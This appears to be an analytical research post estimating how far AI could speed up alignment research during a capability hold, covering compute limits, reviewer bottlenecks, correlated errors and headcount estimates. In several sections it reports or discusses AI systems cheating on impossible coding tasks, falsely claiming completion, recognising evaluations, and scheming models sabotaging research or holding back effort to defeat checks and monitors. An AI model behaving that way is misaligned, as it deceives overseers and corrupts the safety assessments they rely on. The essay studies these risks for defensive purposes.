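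AI speeds up the engineer's own work the most, but the engineer depends most on compute, so most of that advantage disappears. An engineer who can work with small models, with an exponent of 0.8, would get a progress speedup of 3.6. Doubling the compute would raise the first engineer's progress speedup from 2.4 to 3.3 but would barely help the theorist. These estimates may be slightly too low, because the labour speedups already account for some experiments being slow, and the exponent may count part of that delay again.

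Alignment research could even speed up before capabilities research if it needs little compute. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* describes a scenario in which AI helps to solve key problems in alignment theory and interpretability in 2030, while capabilities research still depends on larger computers and doesn't speed up until 2032. In the opposite scenario, capabilities research speeds up first, and alignment research doesn't speed up until 2032 because it lacks new concepts and clear feedback.

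### How far labour can replace compute

In Greenblatt's formula, enough extra labour can always make up for a lack of compute. If labour is a poorer substitute for compute than the formula assumes, a fixed supply of compute caps the pace of research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this cap for capability research, giving labour and compute equal weight. If the elasticity of substitution is about 0.7, which is one estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing, even unlimited labour would make research only 6 times as fast.

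The same formula applies to smaller increases in labour. The last increase in the table, 900 times, is what Forethought assumes for fully automated AI research.

| Elasticity of substitution | 4 times the labour | 10 times | 900 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 30 | None |

Depending on the elasticity, the estimated speed-up in progress ranges from 2 to 30 times with 900 times the labour, but only from 1.6 to 2.0 times with 4 times the labour. The elasticity is therefore crucial for forecasting the effects of full automation, but much less important for near-human AI that makes people three to five times as productive.

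Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible for AI research. With abundant labour, a company could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop unpromising ones early. More efficient algorithms would also let it run more experiments on the same chips. Over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute, so fewer experiments close in size to the largest runs were possible, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This counts against the objection that progress depends on the number of such large experiments.

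In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), Greenblatt gives an example of how extra labour can save compute. Researchers who run many large experiments can tolerate imperfect code or badly chosen settings, but more careful preparation would let them learn as much from fewer runs. An AI agent that found bugs before a run started could save alignment researchers compute in the same way.

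In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They examined how much more compute per employee the companies used as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate was 2.58, which would make labour a very good substitute for compute. When they allowed for experiments becoming more expensive as the largest models grew, the estimate fell to about zero. In that case, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

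The data are too limited to show which version is right. There were only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always one third of training compute.

In alignment research, how much extra labour helps depends on whether findings from small models hold for large ones. If they do, researchers can use the labour to run many small experiments. If they do not, as when Anthropic tried and failed to transfer a method to Claude Sonnet 4, the number of large experiments matters more. A capability hold would let researchers run more of these, because the largest models would stop growing while the supply of chips continued to rise.

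The question was still open in July 2026. In a METR note on the paper *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) write that AI progress could run into shortages of data, compute or experiments, but that the evidence for any of these is not overwhelming. The paper itself calls the findings on labour and compute inconclusive.

They model a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps find better algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their rough figures, the loop can sustain an acceleration without more people or compute only if each additional point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. Even if those 16 points had made staff four times as productive, the gain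 would be only 9% per point. That figure is probably too high, because labour is only one input to research. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 would reduce it to about 5%.

The loop would not operate during a hold, since capability would stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues also propose a survey, which is more useful for alignment because it is an easy way to learn about bottlenecks. It asks managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Suppose the head of an alignment team says that doubling researchers would give 1.5 times as much progress and doubling compute would give 1.2 times as much. If the two inputs combine as in Greenblatt's formula, doubling both should give 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 times as much. An answer above 1.8 would suggest that researchers are a poorer substitute for compute than the formula assumes, and an answer below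 1.8 would suggest that they are a better one.

### Forethought's estimate for full automation

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, Forethought, 2025) estimates how much faster AI software, including algorithms and data, would progress if AI took over all of a company's capability research. It assumes that 30 AI systems replace each researcher, each as capable as that person but thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. The median estimate is that progress would initially become 8 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a range of 2 to 32.

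Davidson and Houlden considered several methods, most of which gave higher numbers than the median they chose. Five AI researchers estimated the effect on overall AI progress directly, and their answers imply that software progress would be 10 times as fast. When the same people estimated separate sources of improvement, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the implied figure was 28. A calculation based on researchers' estimates of the slowdown from having less compute gave 21, and a simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would have made the easiest improvements before full automation.

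This estimate is for capability research, not alignment. It assumes that nobody pauses to understand new developments or make sure AI is safe, which is a large part of what alignment researchers do. Alignment results are also harder to check. But some alignment work needs so little compute that it could speed up by more than 8 times if people could trust AI to do it alone. Near-human AI that still needs human direction should produce a much smaller speedup.

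Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* gives a lower estimate for a case in which AI improving AI does not lead to ever-faster progress. With his quick best guesses, automation makes software progress 3.3 times as fast and overall AI progress 2.1 times as fast. Both figures assume that compute keeps growing and AI keeps improving, so the software figure would overstate the speedup if AI capability were held fixed.

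### Copies, waiting and work that must happen in order

Running more copies of an AI helps less than making it faster, because copies may repeat each other's work. In the economic model that gave 15, Davidson and Houlden treat 30 copies as equivalent to making one researcher 30^0.6, or 7.7, times as fast. *Does AI speed up research?* describes an even stronger limit in algorithm optimisation. In March 2026, an agent could find improvements worth about a week of a professional's labour, but running it twice did not produce two weeks' worth, because it had already found most of what it could find.

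Copies of one model also tend to have the same biases. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. AI researchers may still be easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy needs no training and can read all the others' code and results. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time gain, after which further improvements in coordination will themselves require research.

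With more chips, researchers can start more training runs at once. But some calculations in a run depend on the results of earlier ones, so finishing a run sooner often takes faster chips or better methods.

*We spent 2 hours working in the future* (Kwa, 2026) describes a two-hour game that METR ran in March 2026 to explore these delays. Three METR staff simulated two days of work with AI that succeeds half the time on well-defined tasks that take a person 200 hours. Most participants thought they would get 3 to 5 times as much done as with the AI of February 2026, although Kwa warns that they may have been too optimistic.

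Kwa then imagined a METR project that uses such AI to test whether several models can work together to sabotage research while another system monitors them. An agent writes the code in three hours, a job that would have taken at least two weeks in 2024. The project still takes about 42 days, but agents work for only about eight hours of that time. The team spends 10 days waiting for access to an unreleased model, 10 days training public models to be better at sabotage, and 14 days waiting for an AI company to review the findings. Some of these periods overlap.

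If people would have needed four weeks to do what the agents did in those eight hours, the project would have taken about 70 days without AI. AI therefore makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Even if the agents worked instantly, the speedup would hardly change.

Researchers can avoid losing all this time by running several projects at once, until switching between them takes too much time. That doesn't help when one project depends on the result of another. In six months, a team could complete only about four such projects in sequence.

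Agents could shorten some of the waits. Kwa suggests starting long experiments before knowing whether the project will need them. Tom Cunningham, who took part in the game, suggests having agents predict reviewers' comments, so the team can fix obvious problems before asking for a review. A safety team would still need real results and reviews before relying on its conclusions.

### How many human researchers alignment needs

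A forum post, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, contrasts two views of how human and AI work combine. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter who does it:

progress = human work + AI work

In the multiplicative model, AI does most of the research but people have to direct it and judge the results, so AI multiplies what they can do:

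progress = human work × AI multiplier

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and AI raises its output to that of 400 unaided researchers. In the additive model, AI contributes the work of 300 more researchers. In the multiplicative model, it makes each researcher four times as productive. Both models give a speedup of 4 here, but they give very different results if the number of researchers changes.

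| Human researchers | Output in the additive model | Output in the multiplicative model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0 |
| 50 | 350 | 200 |
| 100 | 400 | 400 |
| 200 | 500 | 800 |

If the additive model is right, the field will need few human researchers once AI is good enough, and money for hiring would do more good spent on compute. If the multiplicative model is right, researchers trained today will become more valuable as AI improves. Their understanding matters as well as their number, since a researcher who knows a problem well can direct more AI work on it.

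One reader replied that a shortage of knowledgeable supervisors would not last long. The reader expected researchers' inability to safely use the most capable AI to be a bigger obstacle, and so recommended work on monitoring and control, which would help every area of alignment. Another participant objected that nobody can measure the risk well enough to say when a stronger model is safe to use, and that learning to measure it would require fundamental research.

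Anthropic's August experiments fit the additive model for crisp tasks, because agents found good methods without human ideas once the researchers had built the benchmarks. The multiplicative model seems to fit fuzzy tasks better, because people still have to choose the question and decide what an answer means. One reader of the forum post found language models useful only when the reader almost knew the answer already and so could recognise a wrong one.

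Participants in METR's game had similar difficulties. One spent the second simulated day just trying to understand what colleagues' agents had built. Cunningham felt like the head of a research laboratory who reviews other people's work all day, and thought junior staff would struggle to contribute. If so, an alignment field that relied on AI would need people with years of experience, and could not quickly hire more of them when better AI arrived.

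More capable AI may not remove such limits. The 2026 position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up in step with AI capability. Some forecasters rely on that assumption when they expect most alignment work to happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

Supervision limits the speedup just as review did in the time-share calculation. If directing and checking an AI's project takes a quarter of the time a person would need to do the project, the speedup cannot exceed 4. A team could raise the limit by checking less carefully, but it would then miss more of the AI's mistakes.

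## Discounting for errors that reviewers miss

A progress speedup measures how fast results arrive, whether or not they are right. If AI-assisted research contains more errors than human research, and reviewers miss some of them, the speedup overstates how much faster the field learns.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute argue that undetected errors could lead a company to deploy a dangerous AI system it believes is safe, even if no AI is sabotaging the research. They consider a plan in which a company uses its current agents to work out how to align a more capable generation. People and agents combine their findings into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the new agents are to be scheming, or secretly pursuing aims of their own. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys the new agents,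 which then help to assess the next generation, so a mistake at one stage can affect all the later ones.

If researchers know they cannot align the new agents, they can decide not to deploy them. Bowkis and colleagues focus on the case where researchers have failed but think they have succeeded.

### How a confident assessment can be wrong

Researchers cannot put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and watch whether it does, so they have to judge it from proxies such as honesty tests, models trained to misbehave, or patterns of activity inside a network. These proxies can mislead. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misbehaviour because it recognised the tests. The score was correct, but the obvious conclusion, that the model behaved well, was wrong.

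Judgements of this kind are fuzzy tasks. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. For example, people can reliably tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they cannot write down a rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Asking more people helps little, because they tend to make similar mistakes. For example, most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. Physicists gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905.

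Physicists recovered from their errors because experiments kept testing their ideas. Psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to verify, have corrected their errors less well. In alignment, the decisive test of a safety assessment is to deploy the system, which could be catastrophic if the assessment is wrong. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the institute's alignment team, suggests this could be why alignment is harder to automate. Capability researchers can usually try something and adjust based on the result, but alignment researchers may lack tasks where this is safe.

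This part of the argument is strongest for the final assessment, because most individual alignment experiments are safe to repeat and a later experiment can expose an error in an earlier one.

Even if every finding is right within its stated uncertainty, researchers can go wrong when they combine them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models take on personas. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers fail.

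Suppose ten tests each have a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. If they all miss the same flaws because they share a blind spot, the chance is still 30%, the same as with one test.

A partly shared blind spot is more realistic. Suppose each test misses 30% of flaws overall, 10% of flaws are invisible to every test, and the tests miss the other flaws independently. All ten tests then miss a flaw 10% of the time. The first three alone would miss it 11% of the time, so the other seven add almost nothing.

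The last column of the table assumes that researchers initially thought there was a 20% chance of a flaw, and that the tests never raise a false alarm.

| How the ten tests are related | Chance that all ten miss a flaw | Chance of a flaw after the model passes all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6 in a million | 1.5 in a million |
| 10% of flaws invisible to all | 10% | 2.4% |
| One blind spot shared by all | 30% | 7% |

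Being more sceptical of each test does not solve the problem if the reviewer still treats the tests as independent. A reviewer who assumed that each test misses 60% of flaws, twice the true rate, would calculate only a 0.6% chance that all ten miss a flaw.

Findings can be correlated because the agents that produced them share weights and training data, because human reviewers share biases, or because the studies use the same methods. Some of these links are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same interpretability technique. Others may appear suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that relied on the assumption that it couldn't would become unreliable at once. Banks had a similar problem before 2008, because they had estimated how often mortgages would default together using data only from years when house prices were rising.

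An agent could pick out a few key papers, leaving fewer links to work out, but people would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues point to existing safety-case methods that map how pieces of evidence depend on each other, but such a map can include only the links somebody has thought of.

### Why AI's errors may be harder to catch

Alignment research done by humans has all these problems too, so the discount should reflect only how much worse they become with AI. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI to worsen them.

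Developers train AI partly on human approval. Training makes errors rarer when human raters notice them, but it leaves alone or even rewards the errors they miss. The remaining errors are therefore disproportionately the ones people are least likely to notice. Agents also make mistakes that a human researcher would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

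Agents can also produce far more research than people can read carefully, which pressures reviewers to hurry. A larger body of evidence makes it harder to see which findings depend on each other. Eventually, the argument that a very capable system is safe may use concepts that people cannot follow. And if agents start to design the measures of success as well as the methods, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that uses it.

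There is good evidence that current models make errors and misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed such a task in 29% of samples. But these tests don't show that reviewers miss such errors, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many are still fairly easy to catch. In Anthropic's April study, researchers could check the agents' methods in much less time than it would have taken to invent them. It is plausible that AI's errors will become harder to catch than human ones, but for now this is mostly a prediction.

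The evidence for correlated errors is stronger. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

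Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The grader overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Multiple-choice questions are much simpler than research, but there is little reason to expect models' errors to be more independent on tasks with no answer key.

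How much this affects research with near-human AI depends on who makes the most important judgements. Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage of automation where agents run experiments and try to improve scores, while people choose the targets and assemble the safety assessment. At a later stage, agents invent the measures and write the assessment, and people review their work much as a funding body reviews a grant. The discount should be smaller at the early stage, and a company that held capability at the near-human level could choose to remain at that stage.

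### What checking does to the speedup

Limited review time reduces the speedup, and the errors that reviewers miss reduce it further. Suppose a team without AI produces 20 results a quarter, of which 16 are sound. Its reviewers check all 20 and catch three of the four flawed ones. With AI, the team produces 200 results, but the reviewers have time for only 60. Of those 60, 36 are sound and 24 are flawed. The flaws are harder to see, so the reviewers catch only 12 of the 24.

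| Results per quarter | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | 20 | 200 | 10 |
| Reviewed | 20 | 60 | 3 |
| Accepted | 17 | 48 | 2.8 |
| Accepted and sound | 16 | 36 | 2.25 |
| Accepted but flawed | 1 | 12 | 12 |

The team produces ten times as many results and accepts 2.8 times as many, but gains only 2.25 times as many sound ones. Even that figure overstates the benefit if the accepted flawed results mislead later research. If each one cancels out the benefit of one sound result, the net gain is (36 − 12) ÷ (16 − 1), or 1.6 times. Producing 400 results instead of 200 would not help unless the team became better at choosing which 60 to review.

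The progress speedups in the previous section already include the time that review takes, so applying the limit on reviewers again would count it twice. However, they do not account for accepted results being less reliable with AI than without it. In the example, 75% of accepted results are sound with AI and 94% without it, a ratio of 0.8. Multiplying a progress speedup by this ratio gives the speedup in sound results. For the researcher with a mixed week, this lowers the speedup from 2.2 to about 1.8.

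Nobody has measured this ratio in alignment research. For crisp tasks, 0.9 or more seems reasonable, because the gains in Anthropic's August study also appeared on hidden benchmarks and the monitor found cheating in only a small share of attempts. For fuzzy tasks, a guess of 0.6 to 0.8 allows for errors that are noticeably more common than in human work but do not dominate the AI's work. At 0.6, the conceptual researcher's progress speedup of 2.0 falls to 1.2. Below 0.5, the researcher would make less real progress with AI than without it, while appearing to make twice as much.

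One reader of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues thought it exaggerated the danger of false confidence. The reader argued that people already place less trust in work they have delegated, and will soon learn that AI-generated research contains errors, even if they cannot tell where. A million AI-written papers might then change their minds only as much as a few thousand human-written ones would. In that case, the main harm from undetected errors would be wasted research.

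The objection is a good one for random errors, since a decision-maker who knows that a quarter of results are wrong can give each result less weight. It does not address shared blind spots, as the example of the cautious reviewer shows. But usable knowledge speeds up less than the output of papers, whether people are overconfident or rightly sceptical.

### Sabotage as a separate discount

The errors discussed so far are honest ones. A scheming AI might also hold back its best work while appearing to do its best, or deliberately weaken the research. A few false results in the right places could matter more than many random ones. Carlsmith points out that a scheming AI would design its sabotage to defeat the checks people use, so missing it would usually do more harm than missing an ordinary error.

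Averaging in the risk of undetected sabotage would be misleading, because a decision-maker needs to know both the probability of sabotage and the value of the research if the AI is honest. Suppose a year of research with near-human AI is worth 1.8 baseline years if the AI is honest, and there is a 10% chance that it is sabotaging the work without anyone noticing. If sabotaged research is worth nothing, the expected value is 1.62 baseline years. But 1.62 is not a likely outcome, because there is a 90% chance of getting 1.8 and a 10% chance of getting nothing or, worse, a false assurance that the next system is safe.

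The 10% is only an illustration. In April 2025, Carlsmith thought that the models of that time were quite unlikely to be scheming, and that the first AIs capable of expert-level research might not scheme either if developers trained them in similar ways. But some people he has spoken to think that any AI capable of serious science would scheme by default.

Carlsmith describes three ways to proceed despite the risk. Developers could try to detect and prevent scheming. They could use AIs that work on limited, short-term tasks and have no long-term goals to scheme for. As a temporary last resort, they could use AIs that might be scheming, but only for work that developers can check very thoroughly, and only with strong safeguards against other dangerous actions. The last option suits experiments and proofs much better than conceptual research.

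All of this is easier if people can see what the AI is doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on the UK AI Security Institute's tests, that many properties that let people monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

### Ways to reduce the discount

One response is to start with failures that researchers can measure. Carlsmith would automate empirical alignment research first, then use it to study interpretability, scheming and oversight before automating conceptual research. In Anthropic's two studies, agents made real progress on measured failures, which supports the first step. We don't know whether the second step works.

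Measurable tasks also require more judgement than they appear to. An agent that attacks a model to find its weaknesses has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what the model did. Combining the results into a safety case takes judgement too, though Carlsmith is more confident than Bowkis and colleagues that people can do this for the first automated researchers.

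Human review is the most obvious safeguard, but it is weaker for an AI's work than for a colleague's. Reviewers of a colleague's paper usually also have good reason to believe that the colleague was trying to get it right. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. Evidence about the process is harder to get for AI, so reviewers have to examine the output more closely.

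Companies could also use several different models to check each other. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much this helps. If two checkers each miss a share p of errors, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses, then

share of errors that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

One study tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

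The formula explains why the benefit is so small. If each checker misses 30% of errors, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both miss from 16.6% to 14.5%. Lowering each checker's miss rate to 20% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces that share to 9.8%. A team that has to choose should usually prefer a more accurate checker to one whose errors are less correlated with the other checker's.

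Adding more checkers has limited value for the same reason. Gorbett and colleagues cite Kohli's finding that a panel of nine leading AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Even a different type of AI judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised judging systems called decision models, and found that the language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these may not have been real errors, because the human raters who supplied the correct answers sometimes disagreed.

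AI review can still catch serious mistakes. When Li and colleagues had agents build benchmarks, an AI judge noticed that one benchmark gave away its answers in files that were supposed to contain neutral evidence. A judge also found that a source described as a textbook chapter was a copy of a university homepage. The judges ran on the same model as the agent that built the benchmarks, so one copy of a model can sometimes catch mistakes that another copy missed.

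How much such a filter helps depends on which errors it removes. In the earlier example, 120 of the 200 results were sound and 80 were flawed, and reviewers could recognise half of the flawed ones. Suppose an AI judge removes 40 flawed results before reviewers see them. If these are the 40 that reviewers would have caught, the 60 results they review now include 45 sound ones instead of 36, but a quarter of what they accept is still wrong. If the judge instead removes half of the flawed results that reviewers would catch and half of those they would miss, the share of accepted results that are wrong falls to about 14%.

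Researchers can also detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. Depending on the dataset, this test revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It cannot reveal an error if the model consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, and few conclusions in alignment research have such clear opposites.

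Another proposal is to train AI on crisp tasks and rely on its skill carrying over to fuzzy ones. For example, a developer might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it also becomes good at designing new ones. People sometimes cite AI's skill at writing as evidence that this works. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly well, so developers can train models on it directly. Writing therefore provides little evidence about tasks where human judgement is unreliable. The two rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI's judgement still lags well behind its engineering.

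Developers could test generalisation on research finished after the model's training cutoff. They would know the correct conclusions, which would not be in the training data. Good performance on this research would be much better evidence of generalisation than good performance on code.

The remaining approach is to improve oversight. Two AIs could debate a question in front of a human judge, or people could break a difficult judgement into smaller ones. Bowkis and colleagues argue that some of the smaller questions, such as how relevant an experiment is to whether the next agent is scheming, would still be matters of judgement, and that existing methods have no good way to recombine answers that are uncertain and correlated. They write that there has been minimal progress on training AI for such tasks, despite considerable effort.

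Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful, because the overseers of near-human AI only have to evaluate work at the level of top human experts, which should be much easier than evaluating a superintelligence's work. He still doubts that a large team of untrained people could evaluate new work in string theory, even with AIs debating it for them.

Researchers can test these methods now. They could give non-experts a task that experts know how to grade, and measure how much a method improves the non-experts' judgement. They could also have one group of agents hide errors in a set of papers, and have people and other agents try to find them. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results that people could check more thoroughly. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those results, to show how much information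 they had kept.

Better oversight could be worth as much as a large increase in output. In the example with 60 reviewed results, reviewers who caught three quarters of the flawed ones instead of half would accept 6 flawed results instead of 12. If each accepted flawed result cancels out a sound one, the net gain would rise from 1.6 to 2.0.

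## Calculating how much research a hold would buy

After the discount for errors that reviewers miss, the yield of a capability hold is

research gained (baseline years) = length of hold (years) × progress speedup × soundness ratio

The soundness ratio compares the reliability of accepted results with and without AI. At a ratio of 0.8, a one-year hold would give the researcher with a mixed week about 1.8 baseline years of research. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) uses a similar unit for physical technology, the number of years of progress at the old human pace that would fit into one calendar year.

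Because the formula multiplies the speedup by the length of the hold, an error in the speedup matters as much as a proportional error in the length. Someone who thinks the speedup is 10 would expect as much research from a one-year hold as someone who thinks it is 2 would expect from a five-year hold.

### The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined possible AI legislation that would include a speed limit on AI improving its successors. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

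The table treats the wait as if it were a full capability hold.

| Progress speedup | Soundness ratio | Baseline months from 60 days | Baseline months from 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 16 | 24 |

Before any discount, a 90-day hold would produce about six months' worth of research at the baseline pace if the speedup were 2, or two and a half years' worth if it were 10.

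But the wait is weaker than a hold, because the company can keep training new models and using its older ones for capability research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such a wait in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day version that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because the rule applies to each new model, but it is still short because the older model that researchers must use in the meantime is only slightly worse than the new one.

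Lifland, who works on the same model, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates are medians of wide distributions and rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

The delay before full automation is the better measure of how much longer AI would stay near the human level. Two extra months of research at 2.2 times the baseline speed, with a soundness ratio of 0.8, would yield about as much as three and a half months at the baseline speed.

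The value of the wait also depends on what people are allowed to do with the new model in the meantime. Amodei's wording forbids only work on capabilities, so alignment researchers could start using the model at once. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a company could use a new model only for safety testing until the period ended. That would be safer if the model turned out to be scheming, but alignment researchers would have to do the rest of their work with the old model.

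### Finnveden's count of AI researchers

Estimates of what a hold would buy can be far larger if they start from the number of AI systems a company could run. In 2023, Lukas Finnveden, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagined a cautious group of developers that keeps its lead over rivals until further progress becomes too dangerous, then stops improving its AI and puts everything into alignment research. He calculated that each month of lead would be worth 15,000 human researchers working for 15 months.

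The calculation starts with computing power. Finnveden supposed that the developers had trained their model for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips, as of early 2023. Those chips could perform about 10^21 operations per second, and the model would have about 11 trillion parameters. Producing one token, a word or part of a word, takes about two operations per parameter. If the chips run at half their theoretical speed, they produce

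10^21 × 0.5 ÷ (2 × 11 trillion) ≈ 23 million tokens per second

Finnveden then assumed that 100 tokens would advance alignment as much as one second of a human researcher's work. At that rate, the chips would do as much work each second as 230,000 human researchers.

He took a speed of 50 tokens per second from his companion post, *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized*, and gave each AI researcher ten parallel streams of thought. Each researcher would then produce 500 tokens per second and work five times as fast as a person. It would also work 24 hours a day instead of 8, so in one month it would do 5 × 3 = 15 months of human work.

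There should be 46,000 such researchers (23 million ÷ 500). Finnveden got about 15,000 because he divided 230,000 by 15 instead of 5. The 15 includes the longer working day, which lets each AI researcher do more but doesn't reduce how many the chips can run. With his inputs, a month of lead is worth about 690,000 researcher-months, three times his result.

His inputs are now more than three years old. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's stock of Nvidia Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could produce running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. The estimate falls as the model has to read more text per request, from 20 billion tokens per second for short requests to 6 billion for requests of a length typical of coding agents and 500 million for very long ones.

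Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* now also provides some evidence on Finnveden's guess of 100 tokens per second of human work. It reports that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. That is 28 to 280 tokens per second, so the guess was reasonable for programming.

The next table repeats the calculation, assuming that a company devotes a tenth of those Blackwell chips to alignment research during a hold. Leading models ran at about 30 to 60 tokens per second for each user in the spring of 2026, and the table uses 40.

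| Step | Finnveden's inputs, 2023 | Newer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 23 million | 600 million |
| Tokens per researcher-second | 100 | 100 |
| Tokens per second for each AI researcher (ten streams) | 500 | 400 |
| Months of work per AI researcher each month | 15 | 12 |
| AI researchers running at once | 46,000 | 1.5 million |
| Researcher-months per month of hold | 690,000 | 18 million |

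The last number could range from 0.5 million to 200 million across the lowest and highest figures for requests and tokens per task. Epoch AI expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, which would raise that number by the end of 2026. But Epoch AI thinks Kimi K2.6 is much smaller than a leading closed model such as GPT-5.5, so a company would get fewer tokens from its best system.

### Why headcounts overstate progress

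Eighteen million researcher-months is 1.5 million years of human work, done in a single month. If that were a fair measure of progress, a hold of a few days would be enough to finish alignment research.

Finnveden wrote that he had "more-or-less made up" the figure of 100 tokens, and that replacing a whole researcher with a fixed number of tokens was unrealistic because AI has such different strengths from people. The newer evidence doesn't remove that problem, because GPT-5's token counts come from software tasks that AI can already do. No number of tokens would have made it produce good conceptual research if it lacked the judgement. Epoch AI similarly says that its estimate that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers" doesn't mean OpenAI could replace 7 million people.

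Finnveden also expected human supervision to limit the work, because supervisors are slow and few. If 1,000 people oversaw the 46,000 AI researchers in the corrected calculation, each person would be responsible for 690 researcher-months of work every month. Someone working 160 hours a month would have about 14 minutes to direct and check each researcher-month.

Even without supervisors, limited compute, waiting and duplicated work would keep progress from speeding up as much as labour increased. If the alignment field had 1,000 human researchers, the corrected calculation would multiply its labour by 690. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate was that a 900-fold increase in capability research would produce a speedup of only 8 times.

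AI use can also rise much faster than progress. According to Tunguz, OpenAI's median researcher was using $600 of AI a day by mid-August 2026, about 40 times as much as in late March. If research had risen in proportion to AI use, OpenAI's researchers would have achieved as much in one week of August as in about 40 weeks at their late-March pace.

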